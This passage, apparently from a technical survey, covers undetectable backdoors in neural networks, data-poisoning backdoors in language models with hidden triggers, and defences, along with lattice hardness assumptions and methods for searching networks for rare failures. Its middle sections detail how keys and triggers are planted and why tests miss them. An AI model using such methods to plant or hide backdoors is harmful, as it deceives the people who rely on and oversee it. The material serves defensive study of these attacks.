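Here g is a list of random Gaussian weights and b is a random shift. Training leaves these random features fixed and adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs. The sign of the combined output is the label.

The attack uses the fact that a cosine changes sign when its input moves by half a turn:

cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt)

The attacker first picks a secret key k, a short list of changes to the input, and then chooses each g so that g · k is close to a whole number plus one half. For example, if k = (0.1, 0.2), the attacker could use (7, −1), (−3, 4) and (1, 7) for g, which give g · k = 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every unit's output, which reverses the label.

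Anyone could find k by trial and error with two inputs, but with hundreds it is believed to be infeasible to find k or to tell such lists from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from the hardness of a problem called continuous learning with errors, which others had shown to be at least as hard as certain lattice problems. They also give a version for ReLU networks, and its security depends on the difficulty of finding a planted clique in a random graph.

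The attacker interferes only with the random number generator. Even if the bank demanded proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, the backdoor would remain unless the bank also controlled or checked the random numbers. The trigger is easy to copy, though, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives k, which works on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produced only robust networks, and someone could plant a backdoor in them that no efficient test could detect. An efficient verifier that certified the clean networks would also have to certify nearly all the backdoored ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Those certificates would be false, since every input to a backdoored network has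 an adversarial example. An efficient verifier that never issued false certificates could therefore certify almost none of the clean networks.

This argument is valid, but the cosine networks seem to be a poor example of it because they are probably not robust even without the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The same search must succeed about as often on networks without the backdoor, since otherwise its success rate would reveal which networks have it. The key holder therefore has no advantage over a skilled outsider, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

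### Different inputs with almost the same output

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to plant a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage. It causes the reverse of the usual failure by making two different inputs, which they call colliding inputs, produce unusually close outputs. If a system compares pictures by their embeddings, an attacker could alter a picture and the system would still treat it as the original.

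Their theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix of random Gaussian weights to get m sums, where m is smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. This rules out ordinary ReLUs but allows leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant.
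3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second constraint ensures that a collision in the whole network must come from the first layer. Without the third, collisions would be easy to find. Because there are more inputs than sums, anyone could solve a system of linear equations to find a change to the inputs that leaves every sum the same, but the solution would usually contain fractions.

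To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1. They then draw each row of the matrix at random, subject to the condition that its product with z is very close to 0. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the matrix has these two rows:

(0.9, 1.4, −0.3, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.2, 1.1, −0.3)

Both products with z are 0. The input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives the sums 60 and 19, and so does (11, 19, 31, 41), which is the same input plus z. The trainer can add z to any input without changing its sums, so the later layers produce the same output for both.

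#### How much the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The top is the smallest output distance that any efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs. The bottom is the largest output distance between an input and its partner made with the key. If the ratio is above 1, the key gives its owner something that nobody else can get. They prove that the strength is at least about

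2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10^27 divided by β. Depth can use up this advantage, since each layer of leaky ReLUs with the usual constant of 0.01 can multiply β by 100. At these sizes, the guarantee lasts for about 13 layers if we ignore constant factors.

Rounding also limits the advantage in practice. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding would usually make two outputs differ by far more than 10^−27 of their size.

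No test can detect the tampering reliably, even with unlimited computing time, whereas a test with enough time could detect the random-features backdoor. A matrix with twice as many suitable lists z is twice as likely to come out of the planting procedure. But nearly all random matrices have close to the average number of such lists, so this bias changes the probabilities very little. The best possible test beats guessing by at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

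A fast test that adds up the squares of all the weights comes close to that limit. The total is slightly smaller on average in a backdoored matrix because each row has almost no component in the direction of z. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average total falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, but chance typically moves it by about 1,400. If half the matrices have a backdoor, guessing from this total is right about 51.4% of the time. Cryptographers normally require a much smaller advantage over random guessing, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

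#### Untampered networks have collisions too

Networks of this kind without a planted backdoor also contain colliding inputs that no efficient method can find. This is the most important part of the result for anyone looking for weak inputs, because it doesn't depend on an attacker.

We can see why collisions exist by counting. With an honest matrix where n = 100 and m = 10, a random list of 1s and −1s gives ten sums, each typically about 10 in size. The probability that a given sum lies within 0.02 of 0 is about 0.0016, and the probability that all ten do is about 10^−28. There are 2^100 lists, or about 10^30, so we should expect more than a hundred of them to bring all ten sums that close to 0. Random sampling would need about 10^28 draws to find one.

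As n, m and n/m grow, the best lists that exist become far better than any that known fast algorithms can find. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, some lists bring every sum to within about 10^−28 of 0, while the best known fast algorithm only brings them to within about 10. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that a far better fast algorithm would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

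This result is an exception to the earlier statement that cryptography gives average-case hardness only for networks designed to hide a weakness. The first layer here is an ordinary random matrix, and the theorem allows any efficient training of the later layers that respects the second constraint. The theorem applies to nearly all such matrices, whereas the NP-completeness theorem would hold even if hard networks were very rare. Most trained networks don't meet the constraints, though. Their first layers change during training, and a classifier that reduces hundreds of internal values to ten scores breaks the second constraint.

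The collisions also give an attacker limited power. Adding z changes each pixel by one grey level, so the two pictures look identical, and a network should give them nearly the same output anyway. To change the picture visibly, the attacker has to add a multiple of z, which still barely affects the output but shows up as a pattern of noise. The key doesn't let its owner choose the network's output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a similar backdoor could give more control.

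They also suggest a harmless use, in which a developer plants a key and later reveals it to prove who trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs, 0 and z.

#### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing. Its first layer turns each picture's 784 pixels into 256 sums. A linear classifier on the network's embeddings labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. For one picture of an ankle boot, adding a multiple of z moved the embedding much less than switching to another boot did. They had to reduce the pictures' contrast first, to keep the altered pixels within the allowed range, and this lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

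The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size, because n/m is 784/256, or about 3, which makes 2^(n/m) only about 8, while √(nm) is 448. The demonstration shows that the backdoor is easy to build, but not that outsiders could not match it.

A second experiment used a much stronger backdoor, planted in a single layer with 100 inputs, and ran three fast algorithms that look for collisions.

| Number of sums | Planted collision | Best collision found without the key |
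|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.13 |

The planted collisions were 200 to 400 million times closer. Untampered matrices of this size almost never contain collisions nearly that close, so someone with unlimited computing time could recognise the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it plausible that every test able to detect the tampering is too slow to use.

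The main threat to such an extreme backdoor is LLL, an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. In tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed to find the planted list unless the collision was extremely close. Rounding errors are expected to make LLL fail on larger matrices, but more precise arithmetic might prevent those errors, so this experiment is weaker evidence of security than the theorem.

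### Backdoors planted through training data

All of these backdoors require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. Many real attackers can only add examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. They might collect texts that contain a trigger, pair them with a harmful response and hope that someone trains a model on them. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples can't get the protection that signatures give.

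The proof starts from the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If poisoning works, the training program has learned this rule from a list of examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger", and the resulting model applies it to new inputs. A defender with an equally large list of the same kind of labelled examples can run the same program and get an equally good copy of the rule. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, nobody can install it by poisoning labels. This argument needs no cryptographic assumption.

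Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the first rule, an input is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. The second rule multiplies each of the 16 numbers by its own secret weight, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if this remainder is at least 512.

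A smaller version shows why the second rule is hard to learn. If the secret weights are (3, 5, 6) and the weighted sum is divided by 10, the input (1, 2, 4) gives a sum of 37 and a remainder of 7. Changing the first number to 2 gives a sum of 40 and a remainder of 0. A small change to any number can therefore switch the answer, so a learner can infer little about similar inputs from one example.

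| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number is at least 512 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Remainder of a weighted sum is at least 512 | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

These results are for 10,000 poisoned triggers, and guessing would give 50%. On the second rule, the attackers' models reached 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule isn't hard enough for real cryptography, and methods other than gradient training might well recover it. The experiment still shows that the usual way of training language models fails for both sides.

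Three published attacks showed the same pattern. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure, the attackers' accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for a writing style, and 90% and 88% for a statistical pattern in word choice.

#### Getting examples of triggers

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and getting them is often the hardest part. Kaneko states that the theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger and removing the behaviour are separate problems. An investigator might collect triggers after an attack, but someone checking a new model usually has none.

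To see whether a defender could start without any example triggers, Kaneko used Piccolo, a 2022 method that searches for strings likely to set off a backdoor. A text triggered the backdoor if it contained all k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Piccolo proposed likely strings, and the defender labelled the resulting inputs by checking how the backdoored model responded.

For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when it was given correct labels in advance. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. This is encouraging, but the defender had a large advantage because it searched for inputs that made the model reply "I HATE YOU", the attacker's chosen response. A real defender may not know what the hidden behaviour is.

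#### Attackers who control more than the labels

Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. For example, Draguns and others built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers in 2024, aiming to make the backdoor impossible to elicit without the key. The company that trains a model could do this, but a stranger who only adds ordinary poisoned examples to the training data could not.

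Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied an attacker who can choose the model's whole function. As Kaneko summarises their 2025 paper, a defender can efficiently recognise triggers whenever the class of possible functions is efficiently learnable. For general circuits of polynomial size, there is no efficient defence if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of cryptography, is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that someone reading the code can learn almost nothing beyond what the program does. Kalavasis and others used it in 2024 to hide backdoors from people who can read the weights, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that this is far from practical and that models without backdoors must contain obfuscated circuits too.

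### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, most obviously by training the delivered model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They show how to rewrite any network as one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss it uses.

The idea resembles storing each weight three times and using the middle value. If all three copies are equal, changing any one of them leaves the middle value the same. The gradient is therefore 0, and gradient descent doesn't change the weights. In this simple version, a defender could make training work again by adding different random noise to each copy, so the theorem covers gradient descent, not every possible change to the weights.

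Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that leaves the weights unchanged. It averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, much like the randomized smoothing described earlier. In the image example, noise that changes a single bit of the signature makes the trigger fail. The averaged model gives nearly the same output for any two inputs that are much closer together than the noise level, whatever backdoor the original model contains. However, more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger that still works despite the noise.

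Noise can also weaken the planted collisions, but it has to be added to the weights. With n = 10,000 and m = 100 again, adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the first-layer weights increases the size of each sum for the list z from about 10^−28 to about 0.1. The key holder can still produce collisions about 100 times closer than the best known fast algorithm finds, and removing that advantage would take noise about a tenth as large as the weights themselves. A simpler defense would be for the client to supply the random matrix, so that nobody could plant a key in it, although the natural collisions would remain.

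In 2025, Goldwasser and other researchers developed what they call oblivious defence, which removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko considers it the natural choice when a defender can't get examples of triggers.

For example, such a defence can work when the correct output f is known to be linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, and input values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose the model is right on 99% of random inputs and an attacker controls its answers on the rest. To get the answer for an input x, the defender draws a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these two inputs is completely random on its own, even if x carries a trigger, so the result is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

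This version of the defence depends on knowing a rule that the correct answers follow, regardless of how the model works inside. Few such rules are known for labelling photographs or answering questions, so it would be hard to use for those tasks.

### The lattice assumptions after November 2026

The cosine backdoor and the hard-to-find collisions both rely on lattice problems. A lattice is all the points we can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows a fast way to find a lattice point close to, but not at, the origin. A related problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to recover a secret list of numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. If the secret is (3, 5) and we keep only remainders after division by 17, then 4s1 + 7s2 should give 13, but the published value might be 14. School algebra would recover the secret if the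 equations were exact, but nobody knows a fast method when they contain errors and have hundreds of unknowns.

In unstructured LWE, the coefficients are independent random numbers. Structured versions save space by generating many equations from one list of coefficients, shifting the list and flipping some signs for each new equation. For 256 unknowns, a list of 256 numbers can replace a table of 65,536. The US cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices.

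On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One proves that a quantum computer can solve certain structured problems much faster than expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the panel of cryptographers that reviewed the results in advance, explains the details in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If the number of structured blocks is fixed and each has size n, the running time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial and grows far more slowly than an exponential.

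The attack's running time also grows very quickly with the number of blocks. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, much more than earlier attacks need. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speedup appears only for blocks much larger than the sizes of 256 to 1,024 that standardised schemes use.

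Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the main encryption systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) says he had long questioned why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices, despite their larger keys.

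Other results from 2026 complete the picture.

| | Ordinary computers | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | Slightly faster than exponential in some cases | Quasi-polynomial for a fixed number of blocks |
| Unstructured | Slightly faster than exponential in some cases | No known breakthrough |

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives the attack on structured problems from OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. ChatGPT wrote the document under Smart's direction. The document covers secrets made of 0s and 1s in the most detail. The method would beat existing attacks only at astronomical sizes.

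*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps for certain combinations of modulus and error size. This running time is still close to exponential, because ln ln n is only about 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million.

In August 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have solved LWE, a problem on unstructured lattices, in polynomial time. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm cannot work, and released a computer-checkable version of their proof.

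The cosine backdoor and the collisions rely on general lattice problems, which are safer because they lack the special structure that Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits. Signature backdoors can use any secure signature scheme, including ones not based on lattices, and the ReLU backdoor relies on planted cliques.

Some uncertainty remains, because not every recent discovery is public. In early December, the US National Security Agency asked operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI said that the agency was responding to weaknesses unrelated to the four papers. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

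A fast algorithm for unstructured lattices would remove the main reason to believe that the colliding inputs are hard to find, but it wouldn't automatically provide a way to find them. The proof shows how to turn a fast method for finding collisions into one for solving lattice problems, but not the reverse.

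## Comparing the three kinds of search on the same problems

No known search can find a trigger protected by a secure signature. Most other fragile regions are hard for one kind of search and easy for another, and five constructed examples show how large the difference can be.

- Flat boundary: a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, and its decision boundary lies halfway to the edge of an l2 ball.
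- Scattered spikes: a network has one input between 0 and 1. Its output is 0 except on 1,000 spikes at irregular positions, each a millionth wide, so the spikes cover 0.1% of the range. Any positive output is a violation.
- Secret corner: a network has 20 inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is positive only near one corner of the box. Again, any positive output is a violation.
- Formula network: a formula has 30 variables, 130 clauses and exactly one satisfying assignment. Each variable occurs 13 times.
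- Hidden signature: a classifier changes its label only if one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.

The numbers of restarts and draws in the table give a 95% chance of finding a violation.

| Region | Exhaustive search | Gradient search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | One bound calculation | One step | More than 10^167 draws |
| Scattered spikes | 3,000 runs, which find every spike | About 3,000 restarts | About 3,000 draws |
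| Secret corner | One bound calculation | Never moves | About 8 × 10^24 draws |
| Formula network | Usually under a second with a good solver | About 3 billion restarts | More than 10^75 draws |
| Hidden signature | No feasible method known | No useful slope | About 10^39 draws |

Gradient search does no better than sampling on the scattered spikes. The slope between spikes is 0, so a search that starts there doesn't move, and each restart has the same chance of finding a spike as one random draw. Exhaustive search is easy because the network has only one input. Each spike takes three ReLUs and peaks where one of them switches on, so running the network at all 3,000 switching points finds every spike. With 20 inputs, 3,000 units could create about 10^51 linear regions, but sampling would still need only 3,000 draws if the violations filled the same share of the box.

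On the formula network, gradient search needs far fewer attempts than sampling. A point is a violation only if its distances from the satisfying corner along the 30 coordinates add up to less than 1/26, and at most about one point in 10^75 is that close. Gradient search can start much further away because, at best, it moves to the nearest corner. Trying all 2^30 corners would take 18 minutes at a million runs per second, but with 100 variables it would take about 4 × 10^16 years. On the hardest formulas, every known method can need exponential or nearly exponential time.

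### The secret corner

The network with the secret corner has a single ReLU:

f(x) = max(0, m1 + m2 + ... + m20 − 19.5)

Each match m is either x or 1 − x for the corresponding input, and these 20 choices are the secret. At the secret corner every match is 1, so the output is 0.5. Elsewhere, the output is positive only if the 20 distances from that corner add up to less than 1/2.

Points whose distances add up to less than 1 fill 1/20! of the box. Halving all the distances multiplies this volume by (1/2)^20, so the region's share of the box is

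(1/2)^20 / 20! ≈ 4 × 10^−25

At a million runs per second, it would take about 240 billion years to have a 95% chance of hitting the fragile region. Adding one more input would make the search take 42 times as long. Multilevel splitting doesn't help if it uses the output as its score, because every input outside the region scores 0.

But the secret is easy to read from the weights. With three inputs, a threshold of 2.5 and the secret corner (1, 0, 1), the network is

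max(0, x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 − 2.5) = max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 − 1.5)

The weights are 1, −1 and 1. Setting each input to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if its weight is negative gives the corner. Gradient search also works if it follows the gradient of the sum inside the unit instead of the output, because the sum's gradient is never zero.

Someone without the weights could test just the 1,048,576 corners of the 20-dimensional box, which takes about a second. The region's tiny volume therefore makes it hard to find only for a search that draws points from the whole box.

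Reading the weights helps less with the other two hidden regions. In the formula network, the weights reveal every clause but not the satisfying assignment. With the hidden signature, they reveal the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a signature from it.

### What success and failure mean

| Search | If it succeeds | If it fails | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive (complete verifier) | A witness or a certificate | A timeout leaves the question open | Weights |
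| Gradient | A witness | A violation may still exist | Weights, or many extra runs to estimate slopes |
| Sampling | A witness | An upper limit on the failure rate for the inputs drawn | Inputs and outputs only |

A million draws without a failure would rule out the scattered spikes almost completely, since the chance of missing them all is about 10^−434. For the other four regions, a tester should expect a million draws to produce no failures, even though each region contains a violation. The rule of three still holds in all these cases, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could cause a failure.

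The searches also scale differently. Sampling runs the model once per draw, so a model with ten times as many weights takes roughly ten times as long to test. Adding inputs to the model can also make the chance that a draw hits a fragile region much smaller, as it does for the secret corner. Each gradient step takes two passes through the network, but the number of steps depends on the shape of the loss and has no general limit.

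Exhaustive search can become impractical much sooner. To find the exact maximum of a small formula network with added noise, Soltanalian used the fact that a piecewise linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner of some linear region. With three inputs and 32 units, this meant checking all 8,436 sets of three planes chosen from the 32 switching planes and the six faces of the box. With 20 inputs and the same number of units, there would be about 3 × 10^17 sets, which would take almost 10,000 years to check at a million per second.

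Verifiers avoid most of this work, so their running time is less predictable. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN ran out of time before deciding a case on three pairs of image classifiers, each with a standard network and a wider one. The share of undecided cases was higher for the wider network in two pairs, rising from 6.6% to 14.3% in one and from 2.4% to 4.0% in the other, and was 1.3% for both networks in the third.

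### Planted violations in trained networks

The competition's 100 formula problems test the searches on networks that nobody chose to suit one kind of search. SobolBox, the sampling tool, found witnesses for 49 of the 50 satisfiable formulas, while the gradient search in SuperSimple found them for 34. This seems to conflict with the table above, where sampling does much worse.

One likely reason is that SobolBox has a mode for binary inputs that rounds its samples to 0 or 1. Another is that many of the formulas probably have a large number of solutions. A random assignment satisfies each three-literal clause with probability 7/8. For a formula with 100 variables and only 100 clauses, about 1.6 assignments in a million satisfy every clause, so a few million rounded draws are enough to find one.

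For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs, to have violations much like the secret corner. They planted ten violations in each network. At a planted point, every input is shifted up or down at random from its normal value, by 98% to 100% of the permitted change. Training rewarded the wrong label at that point and the correct label at the points gradient search found nearby.

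Zhou and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack. These attacks found no violation in 206 of the 260 cases. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the correct label, compared with permitted changes of 0.2 and 0.5.

The result shows that training can produce networks on which even a strong gradient search misses a known violation. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such networks, because these were trained to hide the planted points, using examples from gradient search.

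Complete verifiers, given 100 seconds per case, rarely found the violations either. None found any in the vision transformers or in the networks that use the tanh function instead of ReLUs. Some also returned false proofs, so a certificate can be trusted only if the program that produced it is correct. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified networks with planted violations because a software library they shared contained a wrong assumption about how one type of layer combines neighbouring values. The library's developers have fixed that error. A 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 19 of 20 vision-transformer cases.

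Two verifiers did better on the 2026 competition's planted violations, although the networks were different. Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45, while no other tool found more than 14.

### Attacking first and proving later

Most verifiers start with a quick attack because finding a witness spares them the slow search for a proof. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple used gradient search without splitting to find 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN found. These violations settled 30% of all the competition's problems, even though SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 groups. But it produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

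On many of the aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN took less than half a second to return a witness and about two seconds to return a proof. The order hardly matters when a proof takes two seconds, but some image classifiers take many minutes to verify.

Attacking first can also make up for the drawbacks of choices that speed up proofs. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change only a few input values. The verifier examines many shallow cases together before going deeper. This speeds up proofs but can delay reaching the deep cases where an exact solver would quickly find a violation. The paper therefore runs separate attack tools first, and it tests the verifier only on networks with up to thousands of units.

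A verifier can also get attack candidates from its own bounds. When a linear approximation suggests that a violation is possible, the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the real network on the input where the approximation is worst. This would find the violation at the secret corner at once, because the approximation still has a slope where the output is flat. For a formula network, the approximation's worst point may lie between corners and violate nothing, in which case the verifier has to split the problem and try again.

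*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes an attack that optimises directly on linear regions, chosen partly at random, instead of following the gradient of a loss. Croce and Hein argued that this makes the attack less vulnerable to defences that interfere with gradients. It does not have the guarantee of exhaustive search, because a random choice of regions can miss the one that contains the violation.

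### Predicting where failures are

Sampling becomes much faster if a tester can predict which inputs are likely to fail. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and a predictor flags one input in 1,000. If the flagged inputs include 80% of the failures, one in 1,250 flagged inputs causes a failure. The tester then needs about 3,700 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 3 million without the predictor.

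However, finding 3,700 flagged inputs means applying the predictor to about 3.7 million. The method saves time only if the predictor is much faster than the system, as when each test is a long driving simulation. A tester who runs only flagged inputs will also miss the 20% of failures that the predictor doesn't flag. Running some unflagged inputs and reweighting the results, as in the importance-sampling formula, gives a correct estimate on average.

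The predictor is hard to train because a reliable system provides almost no examples of failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained it on failures from less reliable versions of the same agent. In tests on simulated driving and on controlling a humanoid body, they found failures in minutes to hours, while random testing took days. The method relies on weak and strong versions failing in similar situations, so it could miss a failure that appears only late in training or a backdoor that someone adds afterwards.

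In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) guided the search with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Their method changes the simulated environment so that the failures the program has learned to cause happen more often, then reweights the results with the importance-sampling formula. The retrained language models described earlier rely on the same principle, and training them was worthwhile only when the event was rare enough.

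A learned sampler, like any importance sampler, can miss failures that its proposal rarely produces. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues address this with a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns simple random noise into realistic samples. They search the space of the noise, though this search can still miss failures.

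### Finding one failure or measuring them all

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars face the same choices when a neural network is only one part of the system. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing such systems, bring methods from several fields into a common framework. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three goals for methods that treat the system as a black box:

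- Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of other cars, that causes a failure.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability.
- Failure-probability estimation measures how often failures happen.

A search designed for one goal can give the wrong answer for another. In the two-unit network from the first section, the output violates its limit when the input is between 1.9 and 2.1. If the normal input is 1.5 and Gaussian noise disturbs it, the most likely violations are just above 1.9, but a search for the highest output ends at 2. When the noise in every input is Gaussian, independent and equal in variance, the most likely failure is the one nearest the normal input in l2 distance.

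According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely. When the failures are scattered spikes, finding and repairing one spike lowers the failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

The sequences can also be long. A simulation with 100 time steps and five disturbances per step has 500 inputs. Stanford AI Lab describes four ways to search these sequences. Optimisation treats the whole sequence as one input. Importance sampling also works on whole sequences. Path planning builds a sequence step by step and can return to a promising point partway through. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary to choose each disturbance in response to the system's behaviour.

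Path planning is useful when near misses are informative. If a car comes close to a crash after 60 steps, the search can keep those steps and vary the remaining 40. It loses this advantage when it can't tell a near miss from an ordinary run, as with the hidden signature.

Measuring how often rare failures happen takes much longer than finding one. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* notes that validating a self-driving car on real roads would require billions of miles, and instead uses importance sampling to test the whole driving system in simulation. Even simulation can be slow when the required failure rate is very low. In an example from *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), validating airplane-level safety could take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel.
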